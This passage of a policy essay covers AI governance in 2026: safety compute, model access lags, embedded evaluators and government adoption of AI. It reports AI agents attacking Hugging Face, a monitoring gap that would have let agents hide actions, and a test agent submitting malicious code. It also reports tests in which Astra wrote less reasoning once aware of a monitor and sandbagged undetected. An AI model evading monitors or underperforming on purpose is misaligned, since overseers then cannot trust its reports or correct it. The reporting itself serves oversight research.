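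A company can also take compute for safety from its customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, under a regulator that limits how much service customers lose. Taking safety compute from customers doesn't delay new capabilities, whereas taking it from capability research does. That delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes customers wait longer for better models. Which source causes the smaller loss depends on how much customers gain when the takeoff period ends.

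In the model's baseline, diverting compute from customers to safety work and using it early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. The starting probabilities and the rate at which safety research reduces danger are assumptions, so the comparison between sources of compute is more informative than the percentages. That comparison weakens the excuse that a company must give up its lead to devote compute to safety. The company would still lose revenue, which pays for the next round of chips.

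### What companies did under pressure in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* quotes its warning of "a real risk" that capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories at publication and 1,324 soon after. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

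The signatories included senior executives, who could have moved some compute to safety themselves but asked a government for help instead. The letter doesn't make clear whether they believed that slowing down alone would do any company too much harm, or wanted credit for caution without giving anything up.

*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some frontier training and said its new safety monitoring used about 20% more compute. The match with the 2023 figure is a coincidence. The monitoring covers models OpenAI already has, whereas Superalignment was meant to work out how to align much stronger ones. Still, after a public attack, OpenAI devoted an amount of compute to safety that its researchers couldn't get by asking in 2023.

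Anthropic saw no need to pause in August, but by the end of November it had changed course. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, which gives a model its basic abilities.) He said no incident had caused the delay. He said Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before it trained the next generation, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

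The company had gone public eleven days earlier, so investors were very likely to notice the cost. But with a doubling time of four months, a six-week delay is only about a third of a doubling. Smaller-scale research also continued, and Amodei admitted it would make up for some of the delay.

Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were moving, for a total of perhaps 150. This is the clearest case of a developer taking labour away from capabilities, but it's hard to say how large the shift was without knowing the size of the teams these employees left. Headcounts will also matter less as AI does more of the research. A company could double its human safety staff and still give nearly all its AI labour to capabilities, so checking the resources premise will require counting compute.

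### What a checkable promise would contain

Most of the faults in the 2023 pledge are faults of drafting, which a company could fix in an afternoon if it wanted to.

| Term | OpenAI's 2023 pledge | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Work that counts | Anything aimed at superintelligence alignment, by any team | A published list of project types, with a rule for work that also improves products |
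| Total | Compute "secured to date", with no amount given | All compute used in the quarter, weighted by the speed of the chips |
| Timing | "Over the next four years" | A minimum for every quarter |
| Checking | No arrangement | An outside auditor reads the records of which jobs ran on which chips, and publishes the share |
| Shortfall | No consequence | The company starts no new large training run until it has made up the difference |

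Weighting chips by speed matters because of the complaint about old hardware. If safety researchers get 20 of 100 chips, but theirs run at a third of the speed of the others, they have less than 8% of the computing power.

Deciding what counts as safety is harder. A company that spends 6% on alignment and 14% on making its models follow instructions could relabel the second as safety and report 20% without reallocating any compute. An auditor could list such mixed projects separately, so that readers can see how much of the total depends on them. Gan finds a related problem. Among the fixed shares tested in the model, committing to one before anyone knows how productive safety research will be does little harm, unless the safety work also advances capability.

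Companies can fairly object to any fixed share, because a good research director moves resources to the most promising ideas, and a quota could lead to pointless experiments. A lower minimum, with a public explanation whenever the company goes below it, would leave more room for judgement. Even a perfect audit would only show that the compute went to safety, not whether the research was useful. The agents that wrote the two rejected NeurIPS papers show how much compute can be used for work that produces no new knowledge.

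The last row of the table is the one a company is least likely to adopt voluntarily. Amodei argues that voluntary measures are not enough and that only law can secure wide compliance. A law would also remove the fear of being the only company to bear the cost. In the meantime, one of the embedded evaluators he has proposed could serve as the auditor. If the auditor reported a month after the end of each quarter, the public would learn of a shortfall within about four months of its start. Superalignment's shortage went unreported in the press for more than ten months, and nearly three years passed before a figure was put on it.

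## The gap between developers' AI and regulators' AI

Outsiders took nearly three years to put a figure on the Superalignment team's compute. They can also be slow to learn which models a company has. The reach premise requires public bodies to get AI tools and use them in time, and whether they get them is mostly up to developers. The access lag is the time between a developer having a model and public bodies being able to use or test it.

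How much an official can do depends on her access to a model. She might use it for her own work, such as searching a company's incident reports. She might only be able to test it, usually for a few weeks and on terms the developer has agreed to. Or she might know only that it exists and roughly how capable it is. A ministry can pay for a company's chatbot without hearing about the stronger model the company's engineers are using.

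### Models that only their makers use

Internal deployment means that a company's own staff work with a model, often before anyone outside can. The clearest dates are for Claude Mythos Preview. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use the model widely, to gain some assurance that it wouldn't damage internal systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic published the card on 7 April. Anthropic's researchers estimated in the March poll that the model quadrupled their output, so by their account it was already helping to build its successors.

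Anthropic did give the model to some external testers in those weeks, including government organisations that it doesn't name. But its most recent Risk Report, which came out at about the time staff got the model, covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's policy requires these reports to cover an internal model only if the company decides that the model could add significant risk.

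OpenAI tightened its rules for internal use after the Hugging Face attack. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encrypted copies of the model, monitoring that can page a person to stop a job, alignment tests that the model must pass before staff can use it, and an initial period of restricted use. These are sensible measures, but the company designed them and decides whether it has met them.

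### Dates and doublings

In the table, a blank means that no date is public or that the step hadn't clearly happened.

| Model (all dates 2026) | Internal use | Developer describes it publicly | Government testing | Restricted release | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | 7 April | Before 7 April | 7 April | None; Anthropic decided against it |
| GPT-6 Astra | "Weeks before launch" | 7 August | Before 3 September (UK) | 3 September | Planned for the days after 3 September, for paying customers |
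| Claude Mythos 5.1 | | | Anthropic declined UK testing before release | | |

Access to Mythos Preview went first to a dozen founding partners, then to about 40 more organisations, and in June to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Qiaeru's blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). OpenAI also released Astra in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first, and that only a small group of trusted testers had access to its strongest cyber abilities. According to Qiaeru, that group included the US government.

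The next table converts these lags into doublings. The last row uses AISI's July estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, because a public body can always download an open-weight model, even if no developer gives it access to a closed one.

| Lag | Length | Doublings if D is 4 months | Doublings if D is 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from internal use to first partners | 42 days | 0.3 | 0.7 |
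| Mythos Preview, from internal use to 150 organisations | 3.2 to 4.1 months | 0.8 to 1.0 | 1.6 to 2.1 |
| Astra, from public statement to first release | 27 days | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Closed model to comparable open-weight model | 4 to 7 months | 1.0 to 1.8 | 2.0 to 3.5 |

The Astra figure is a minimum because OpenAI already had the model when it made the statement. Even so, these lags are short next to the 24-month response in the worked example. Adding 42 days to that response would raise the total from 6 doublings to about 6.3, so most of a legislature's delay will have other causes.

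The access lag does much more harm when the danger is inside the company. OpenAI's agents carried out their main attack on Hugging Face in less than three days. A regulator who first hears of a model six weeks after staff start using it can't oversee anything that happens before then. The developer also chooses how long the lag lasts, and most public bodies never got access to Mythos Preview.

### Testing by invitation

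Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models by agreement with the developers and cannot compel a company to take part.

AISI has published the more detailed results, but its access depends on developers' goodwill. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, which caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute.

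A developer's invitation to test a model can also be too short to be of much use. AISI's section of the Astra card covers whether people could monitor the model's reasoning. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem Astra could solve without writing down its reasoning, and found a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about three doublings in one generation, although AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. AISI ran out of time to test Astra working as an agent, the setting in which the Hugging Face attack happened. In long simulated cyber attacks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were also missing from the interface AISI used.

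In the United States, CAISI had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened or no safeguards, because a model that refuses dangerous requests reveals little about what it could do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Much of this work is therefore hidden from the public and hard to judge.

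CAISI also has a weak legal basis. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute that is friendly to the Trump administration, criticises the centre's lack of statutory authorisation and adequate funding. A future administration could redirect it. The brief also compares the ordinary federal salary ceiling of $195,200 with median pay of over $500,000 for software engineers at leading AI companies. Even full access is of little use to a regulator with too few people who can read a training log.

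### Whether the dispute with Anthropic cut agencies off

In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop its limits on using them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If the order had also stopped testing, CAISI would have lost access to the models of one of the strongest developers just as Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally.

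The U.S. government seems to have kept some access to developers' frontier models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who in May called the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing", under updated agreements. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities* reports that Anthropic offered its Mythos model to about 40 organisations in April, including some within the government.

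Neither report names the agencies, so some departments may well have lost tools they relied on. But the dispute was about what the government could do with the models, and both sides had reasons to continue the testing. Four months later, Britain, which had no such dispute with the company, was the one that missed a pre-release test.

### Powers in Brussels

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that underlie most chatbots and agents. It can demand documents, request access to the source code, and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, all without waiting for the developer to offer access. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing a set amount of training compute,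 or of learning that it will.

In principle this closes much of the gap, and the notification duty could give officials their earliest notice of a new model. However, most of the duties apply only to models that a company places on the European market. A recital of the Act exempts a model used purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could claim that exemption for months. The Commission might argue that a model that writes the code for the next commercial model is essential to a product, but nobody has tested this argument. No evaluation under the new powers seems to be public yet, so it's too early to know how the Commission will use them.

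California addresses internal use more directly. Its frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send a state office summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. With a four-month doubling time, developers' AI could advance by three-quarters of a doubling between summaries.

### Evaluators inside the companies

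In September 2026 Amodei and Altman pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

In an earlier pilot with such access, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each placed one researcher at OpenAI to study its internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Testing a finished model from outside probably would not have revealed that weakness. OpenAI says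 it has patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary two months later. The company could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so.

The main dispute of the autumn was over the publication of evaluators' findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that some companies feared evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. People familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish,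 but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, and would pay for the work itself. Faculty, the first evaluator announced, was new to the role, and Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

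OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms with Apollo are described in the most detail. Six people will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports on whether its models could covertly subvert its safeguards. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

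In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi praises the choice of evaluators and is glad OpenAI allowed the work voluntarily, but he thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, pointing out that OpenAI selects which staff Apollo can speak to and limits Transluce to models, documents and researchers it has approved in advance.

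Even with generous access terms, having too few reviewers is a problem. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes the security specialist Jacob Krell: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He notes that large banks have resident teams of examiners and decades of established process. METR's November study of Anthropic had four researchers.

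The evaluators named so far are a handful of private organisations. Their access lag is shorter, but officials learn what they found only when they publish, after redactions. A government could fix this by requiring the full reports or by placing its own staff alongside the evaluators, but either would need a law or another agreement.

### Who should get the strongest models early

The argument for wider early access is that overseers need AI about as capable as the AI they oversee. Planned Obsolescence gives the example that auditors may need AI of their own to keep up with market manipulation if AI makes it subtler and much more frequent. A fixed delay in access matters more as progress speeds up. If capability doubles every four months, a company three months ahead of regulators has models about 1.7 times as capable as theirs. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the company's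 models eight times as capable.

Against this, every additional holder is another place from which the model can leak. In April a small group reportedly got into Mythos through an outside vendor. Anthropic told PYMNTS that it had found no sign of the activity spreading beyond that vendor, but the model had been in restricted release for only weeks. Suppose that each holder has an independent 1% chance of a serious leak:

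| Organisations with access | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 12 | 11% |
| 52 | 41% |
| 150 | 78% |
| 151 | 78% |

Once a developer has given 150 organisations access to its model, adding a careful regulator hardly raises the risk of theft, so that risk is a poor reason to refuse the regulator. It's a better reason at the start, when only the developer has the model, but even then, testing on the developer's own machines would address most of the concern.

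The risk of accidents is harder to dismiss. During one of AISI's cyber evaluations, an agent submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, whereas OpenAI took five and a half hours to start stopping its evaluation on 19 July. AISI staff then reviewed 122 runs and found 19 cases of unsanctioned behaviour in ten of them. AISI also shut off its staff's access to the most capable models. If one of the most experienced public testers can lose control of an agent, a ministry with no such experience probably shouldn't run one without safeguards.

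Testing agreements do least to address the objection that governments could put the models to military use. Safety testers need a model with its safeguards removed, and a unit that attacks foreign networks would want the same thing. CAISI's agreements bring in evaluators from across government and allow classified work, so outsiders have little way to tell whether the models are used only for testing. Anthropic's dispute with the administration shows that a developer can seriously object to how a government wants to use its model. One answer is to set written limits on what testers may do with the model and appoint an inspector who reports to legislators. That would delay access a little, though probably less than another such dispute would.

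The most limited kind of access avoids nearly all of these dangers. A company would tell a regulator that staff have begun to use a new model, what it scored on dangerous-capability tests and which safeguards apply, without giving anyone the model. A company can also do this quickly. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

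### When an older model is good enough

An older model is no substitute for a newer one in testing. OpenAI built 22 challenges around breaking out of software like that in its internal systems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved one, and the newer Astra solved ten. An official who used Sol's results to judge the danger would have badly underestimated it, and a defender who searched the same software with Sol would have missed most of the vulnerabilities Astra could find.

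When monitoring a model, regulators might gain more from complete logs than from a newer monitoring model. In one test, OpenAI told the model Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor with access to everything Astra did caught every successful attack. A monitor with access only to Astra's written reasoning caught far fewer once Astra knew about the monitor, because Astra wrote less down.

OpenAI also instructed Astra to underperform and avoid detection. On a software benchmark, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring flagged about 2% of the cases, even with the full record of the model's work. The company concluded that if Astra tried to hide its abilities, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Government testers face the same problem, since a few weeks with a model that deliberately fails its tests would falsely reassure them. Neither early access nor an equally capable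 overseer has yet solved this problem.

Most of what officials do is less demanding. Summarising public comments, comparing a draft rule with existing law or sorting incident reports doesn't require a model that can break into a hardened browser. A model six months behind the frontier would be one and a half doublings less capable, but an agency might barely notice the difference in this work. Running an open-weight model on its own computers would also protect the agency if a developer changed its mind about supplying one. Whether staff have any good model at hand and regularly use it matters more.

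## How fast governments take up AI

A ministry can buy a good model and still work much as it did before. The adoption lag is the time between a tool becoming available to an institution and its routine use there. Measuring it requires both dates, but governments rarely record when routine use began. They publish counts of projects, licences or trained staff instead, which don't show how long adoption took.

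Counts of AI use cases, licences and training certificates can be hard to interpret. A listed use case could be a chatbot that thousands of people consult every day or a trial by two analysts. An employee with a licence may never open the tool, and a training certificate shows only that she took a course. Surveys can be just as hard to interpret. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) reports a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. More than 70% used AI, but only 18% thought their governments used it effectively.

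### Federal agencies and private firms

US federal agencies must list their AI use cases, so their adoption of AI is easier to track than most governments'. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) combined those lists with job advertisements, official memos and interviews with technologists. The table's 2024 total is calculated from the growth rate, and blanks mark figures that Brookings doesn't give.

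| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use cases | 710 | about 2,130 | over 3,600 |
| Agencies reporting any | 21 | | 41 |
| Average per large agency | | 114 | 211 |
| Average per midsize agency | | 32 | 48 |
| Average per small agency | | 4 | 5 |

The number of AI projects that agencies reported grew fivefold in two years, though some of that growth probably reflects clearer instructions about what to report. Growth slowed over that period, with the number roughly tripling in 2024 and rising 69% in 2025. At the 2025 rate, it would double in about 16 months. Project counts and task horizons are very different quantities, but these figures don't suggest that agencies are speeding up along with the models.

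Five large agencies account for more than half of the list, while the 11 small agencies that reported have 60 projects in total. Of the projects whose stage is given, nearly 60% are pilots or not yet in use. Some offices listed ordinary statistical software such as R, occasionally more than once, and others left it out. The Defense Department doesn't have to report, although *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) put its share of federal AI contracts at 70% to 90%.

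The usual source on AI use by firms is a Census Bureau survey of a large sample of American businesses, run every two weeks. In September 2023 just under 4% said they had recently used AI to produce goods or services, and by the summer of 2025 about 9% said so. The share of firms using AI grew about two-and-a-half-fold, while the federal list grew fivefold.

This doesn't mean that government is ahead. Most firms are tiny, while a huge organisation counts as an adopter if one person in it uses AI. By that standard almost every government has adopted AI. The figures also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In late 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share of firms saying yes nearly doubled.

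Hiring is a better guide to how deeply organizations have adopted AI. Vaintrob reports that private job listings are four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and that the gap is growing. Brookings found that AI appeared in about 8% of federal technical job listings in 2024, up from none in 2016. But the government has posted only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise since the start of 2025, when it began cutting its workforce. Government is very probably behind the private sector, but these figures don't measure the lag in months.

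### Common in the back office, rare in policymaking

The OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, asks governments what they use AI for. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of 36 member countries use it in at least one area:

| Area | Countries using AI, 2023 survey | Countries using AI, 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | 23 of 33 (70%) | 31 of 36 (86%) |
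| Public services | 22 of 33 (67%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Policymaking | 11 of 33 (33%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| Oversight and accountability | Not measured | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The 2025 survey covers only 2023 and 2024 and leaves out the United States and Germany. Many governments have surely done more since. But the use of AI in policymaking, the area that matters most for a response to dangerous AI, barely changed in those two years despite intense excitement about chatbots. The OECD attributes the difference from other areas to policymaking's higher stakes, more contestable judgements and heavier demands on data. Only 13 countries offered training in using AI for policymaking.

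The same source describes an encouraging case, Brazil's Alice system, which scans public purchases for signs of fraud, error and waste. In 2023 it analysed nearly 191,000 purchases and triggered 203 audits, and it cut the time to process an audit from 400 days to eight. That is a fiftyfold speed-up of a real oversight task, five times the speed-up the worked example assumed for detection and analysis. But procurement records come in large numbers and similar formats, and auditors already know what a suspicious contract looks like, an advantage nobody had with the altered test.

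### Twenty-six minutes a day

Britain has measured its government's uptake of AI more carefully than most countries have. From September to December 2024, twelve government organisations gave 20,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an adoption rate of 83%, counting as an active user anyone with a licence who had used Copilot at least once in the previous 30 days.

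The headline result, a saving of 26 minutes a day, was based on users' own estimates. About 7,100 people chose a range from a list, and the analysts averaged the midpoints. People who like a tool may be more willing to answer a survey about it. The Government Digital Service advises readers to consider such estimates alongside other research on their real value.

Two participating departments published their own evaluations. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 users with 2,535 similar staff who had no licence. After adjusting for job, grade and enthusiasm about AI, it estimated that users saved 19 minutes a day. That is probably the better figure, although staff reported their own times, and licences had gone to those who asked first or whose colleagues nominated them.

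The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) asked 1,000 licence holders to keep a diary for a week, and about a third did. It subtracted time spent on output that nobody used and on tasks that people did only because they had Copilot. After these deductions, Copilot saved an average of 1.3 hours on drafting a document and 0.2 hours on an email, but added 0.6 hours to scheduling a meeting. Researchers then watched six people with Copilot and five without it do the same tasks.

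| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people is too small a sample to settle much, and the two groups may have differed in skill. Still, people reported in their diaries that AI saved them time on data analysis, but when observed, those using it took longer and did worse work. Summarising reports with AI was more than three times as fast and more accurate, which should help people who have to read large numbers of incident reports.

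The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved by using AI made staff more productive, and colleagues without AI licences hadn't noticed any improvement. Measuring productivity wasn't a main aim of the study, so this is weak evidence against a gain. Some interviewees said they used the time for policy work or strategic thinking, while others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime.

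Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If officials saved 6% of the nine months spent on detection, analysis and drafting in the hypothetical 24-month response, that work would take about eight and a half months. At a four-month doubling time, the half month saved is an eighth of a doubling. The tenfold speed-up in the worked example would need a different kind of tool or a different way of working.

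Today's agents may be that tool, since the Copilot of 2024 was much weaker. But the trials also show how long governments take to find out. Microsoft began selling Copilot to large organisations in November 2023, and the cross-government trial started 11 months later. Because a trial isn't routine use, the adoption lag was at least 11 months, or nearly three doublings. The Department for Work and Pensions published its evaluation ten months after its trial ended, when the product it had tested was about two and a half doublings old.

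### The bodies that oversee AI

An average across all civil servants could hide a minority who adopt AI quickly. AISI is the best candidate, since its engineers already use frontier models on their own research platform. Brookings reports that a US federal modernisation fund awarded $10 million to the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. But the federal list doesn't separate agencies that oversee AI from the rest, and it leaves out national security work, where some of CAISI's testing happens. It is plausible that a few specialist units overseeing AI adopt it faster than the rest of government, but there is little evidence that other overseers do.

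Policy officials, lawyers and legislators outside those units carry out most of a response, and the British trials had the least encouraging results for policy officials and lawyers. Staff in legal and policy jobs told the Department for Business and Trade that Copilot helped with simple tasks but wasn't particularly useful for their work. One said that in a legal text "it's important that every word is right". The Government Digital Service found that policy teams struggled when their sources disagreed, as sources on AI risk usually do.

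Purpose-built tools may do better. Britain's Parlex searches what members of parliament have said and asked, so that officials can anticipate objections before they introduce a policy. Such a tool might reduce the time officials spend finding out what legislators will accept, as well as the time they spend reading. It is unclear whether AI that drafts rules would help as much.

### Why it takes so long

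The federal budget process begins 18 months before the fiscal year starts, so agencies have to guess that far ahead which AI they will want. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time. Agencies can apply to the modernisation fund to get money sooner, but the applications are long, and the fund generally expects repayment.

Then the agency has to buy the tool. Only 21 of 36 OECD countries offer central help with procuring AI, so many departments work out for themselves what to ask a supplier about data rights, auditing or ending the contract. According to the OECD, a South Korean AI system that drafts requests for proposals cut the time to prepare them by 70%, although drafting may not be the longest part of procurement.

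Federal security approval works best for software that rarely changes, such as a payroll system. FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal use, relies on one large package of evidence at the start. An agency's own "authorization to operate" rests on an assessment at a single point in time, and a major change usually triggers another. A model that its developer replaces every few months may therefore spend much of its working life under review. Surveying users can also be slow, because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires advance approval for some surveys, and that approval can take six to nine months.

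Old data systems also delay adoption. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* describes paper-only records, incompatible formats, and months-long approvals for sharing data between agencies. Better models don't fix these problems. Of nearly 1,500 public-sector projects in a European Commission collection, 58% were still being planned, developed or piloted.

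Agencies also lack people who could fix this. Part of the reason is that AI companies pay more than the federal government, but Brookings also points to slow hiring and poor promotion prospects. The Biden administration recruited AI specialists quickly, but many were still on probation when the next administration made its cuts, which made them easy to dismiss. Agencies use contractors to make up for the shortage. Contractors helped build 72% of the deployed federal systems whose origin is public, and the OECD cites a British estimate that they cost three to four times as much per person as employees.

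Finally, an official who tries a new tool gets the blame if it fails and little reward if it saves money. Technologists told Brookings that they succeeded when a supervisor or a White House directive protected them from blame. Some Copilot users in Britain held back because they weren't sure which information was too sensitive to enter. Officials have reason to be cautious. Automated systems in the Netherlands and Australia wrongly caused many people serious financial hardship, and the Dutch scandal helped bring down a government.

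Most of these delays come from rules and incentives that a government could change, and the federal government is already trying to simplify FedRAMP. Better models alone do not shorten any of these delays.

### Vaintrob's two bad endings

Vaintrob expects the gap between government and the private sector to widen. Companies that use AI well gain money and experience that help them use the next model, while most causes of government delay persist. She also argues that if capability grows faster than linearly, a fixed delay produces a growing gap. Suppose an agency's tools are always a year behind, and the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months. When the best models can complete eight-hour tasks, the agency's can complete one-hour tasks. A year later, the best models can complete 64-hour tasks and the agency's can complete eight-hour tasks. The ratio is the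 same, but the gap has grown from seven hours to 56.

She fears two outcomes. In one, the government never catches up and state capacity collapses. Regulators can't follow what AI companies are doing, and the companies end up regulating themselves. In the other, the government adopts AI late and in a rush after a crisis. Agencies install very capable systems with little testing, few staff who understand them and perhaps only one or two suppliers to choose from. They might also hand over decisions that nobody had the right to delegate.

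The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* warns that governments "may struggle to ever catch up" if they don't build internal AI capacity soon.

Vaintrob's main remedy is for governments to adopt AI steadily now, starting with measures that make adoption faster and safer. These include hiring technical staff, sharing one agency's approval of a tool with others, and cleaning up data. She would prioritise agencies that handle AI security, such as the standards body NIST, the cyber defence agency CISA and the bureau that enforces export controls. Safeguards should be few, strong and easy to follow, because overloaded agencies drop burdensome ones in a crisis.

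She suggests preparing outside the federal government in case this fails. Private auditors or institutions in other countries could take over some oversight if the state became too weak. For the rushed scenario, teams of experts could stand ready for secondment, with tools and training already prepared.

Readers objected that officials who depend on an AI company's products will be less willing to restrict it, because the restrictions would hurt them too. Vaintrob had raised a similar worry and suggested that Microsoft may already benefit from such dependence. She answers that a government without its own expertise, or with a single supplier, would be even easier to influence. This is a reasonable argument for hiring engineers and using several suppliers, but a less convincing one for buying more AI, particularly when contractors build most of what agencies deploy. President Trump's order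 to drop Anthropic's models suggests that dependence doesn't yet prevent the government from acting against a large supplier, but it is weak evidence about whether his administration would impose safety limits of its own.

Another objection is that governments lack the will to regulate AI, not the competence, so better tools won't produce better rules. Vaintrob thinks governments need both. Britain supports the objection, because AISI has the expertise to test models but not the power to require testing. But competence matters once the will exists, and it takes longer to build than a legislative majority.

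Readers also questioned her claim that gradual adoption is safer than a sudden rush, which she supports with reasoning but little evidence. Federal records give some reason to doubt it. In 2025, more than 85% of the deployed systems that agencies classed as "high-impact" lacked some of the required information about risk management, even though agencies had adopted them without the pressure of a crisis. A rush would probably be worse, but slow adoption doesn't ensure that agencies manage the risks carefully.

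Even if the standby teams had a tool ready outside government, agencies would still have to approve it, buy it and train staff to use it during the emergency, and those are the slow steps. Agencies could do that work beforehand, much as lawmakers could vote on a rule before the conditions that trigger it occur. But that would require the government to act early, and the backup plan assumes it won't.

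Some readers objected to the goal itself, because government contracts add to AI companies' revenue and so might speed up development, and because a more effective government is not always a better one. Vaintrob thinks the contracts have little effect on development because private customers and investors spend far more. She partly accepts the second objection but thinks a government too weak to govern AI is the greater danger.

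### If everyone is slow

A more optimistic reply is that every institution adopts new technology slowly. If firms and criminals need years to make real use of AI, the harms will also take years to arrive, and a government that adopts AI just as slowly will still be able to respond in time.

Census figures show that most firms had not yet used AI in production by 2025, and a Deloitte survey in 14 countries found that many companies, like many governments, had moved fewer than a third of their generative AI experiments into full use. Dangers that grow with everyday use, such as unfair hiring software or the loss of certain jobs, will probably spread only as fast as organisations adopt the tools. For these dangers, an agency a year or two late may still have time to correct its course.

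But the average firm's speed of adoption is a poor guide to dangers that need only a few fast adopters. Criminal groups don't wait for FedRAMP authorization or next year's budget. If one gang in a hundred learns to use a new model within a month, hospitals have to deal with that gang even if the other 99 are slow.

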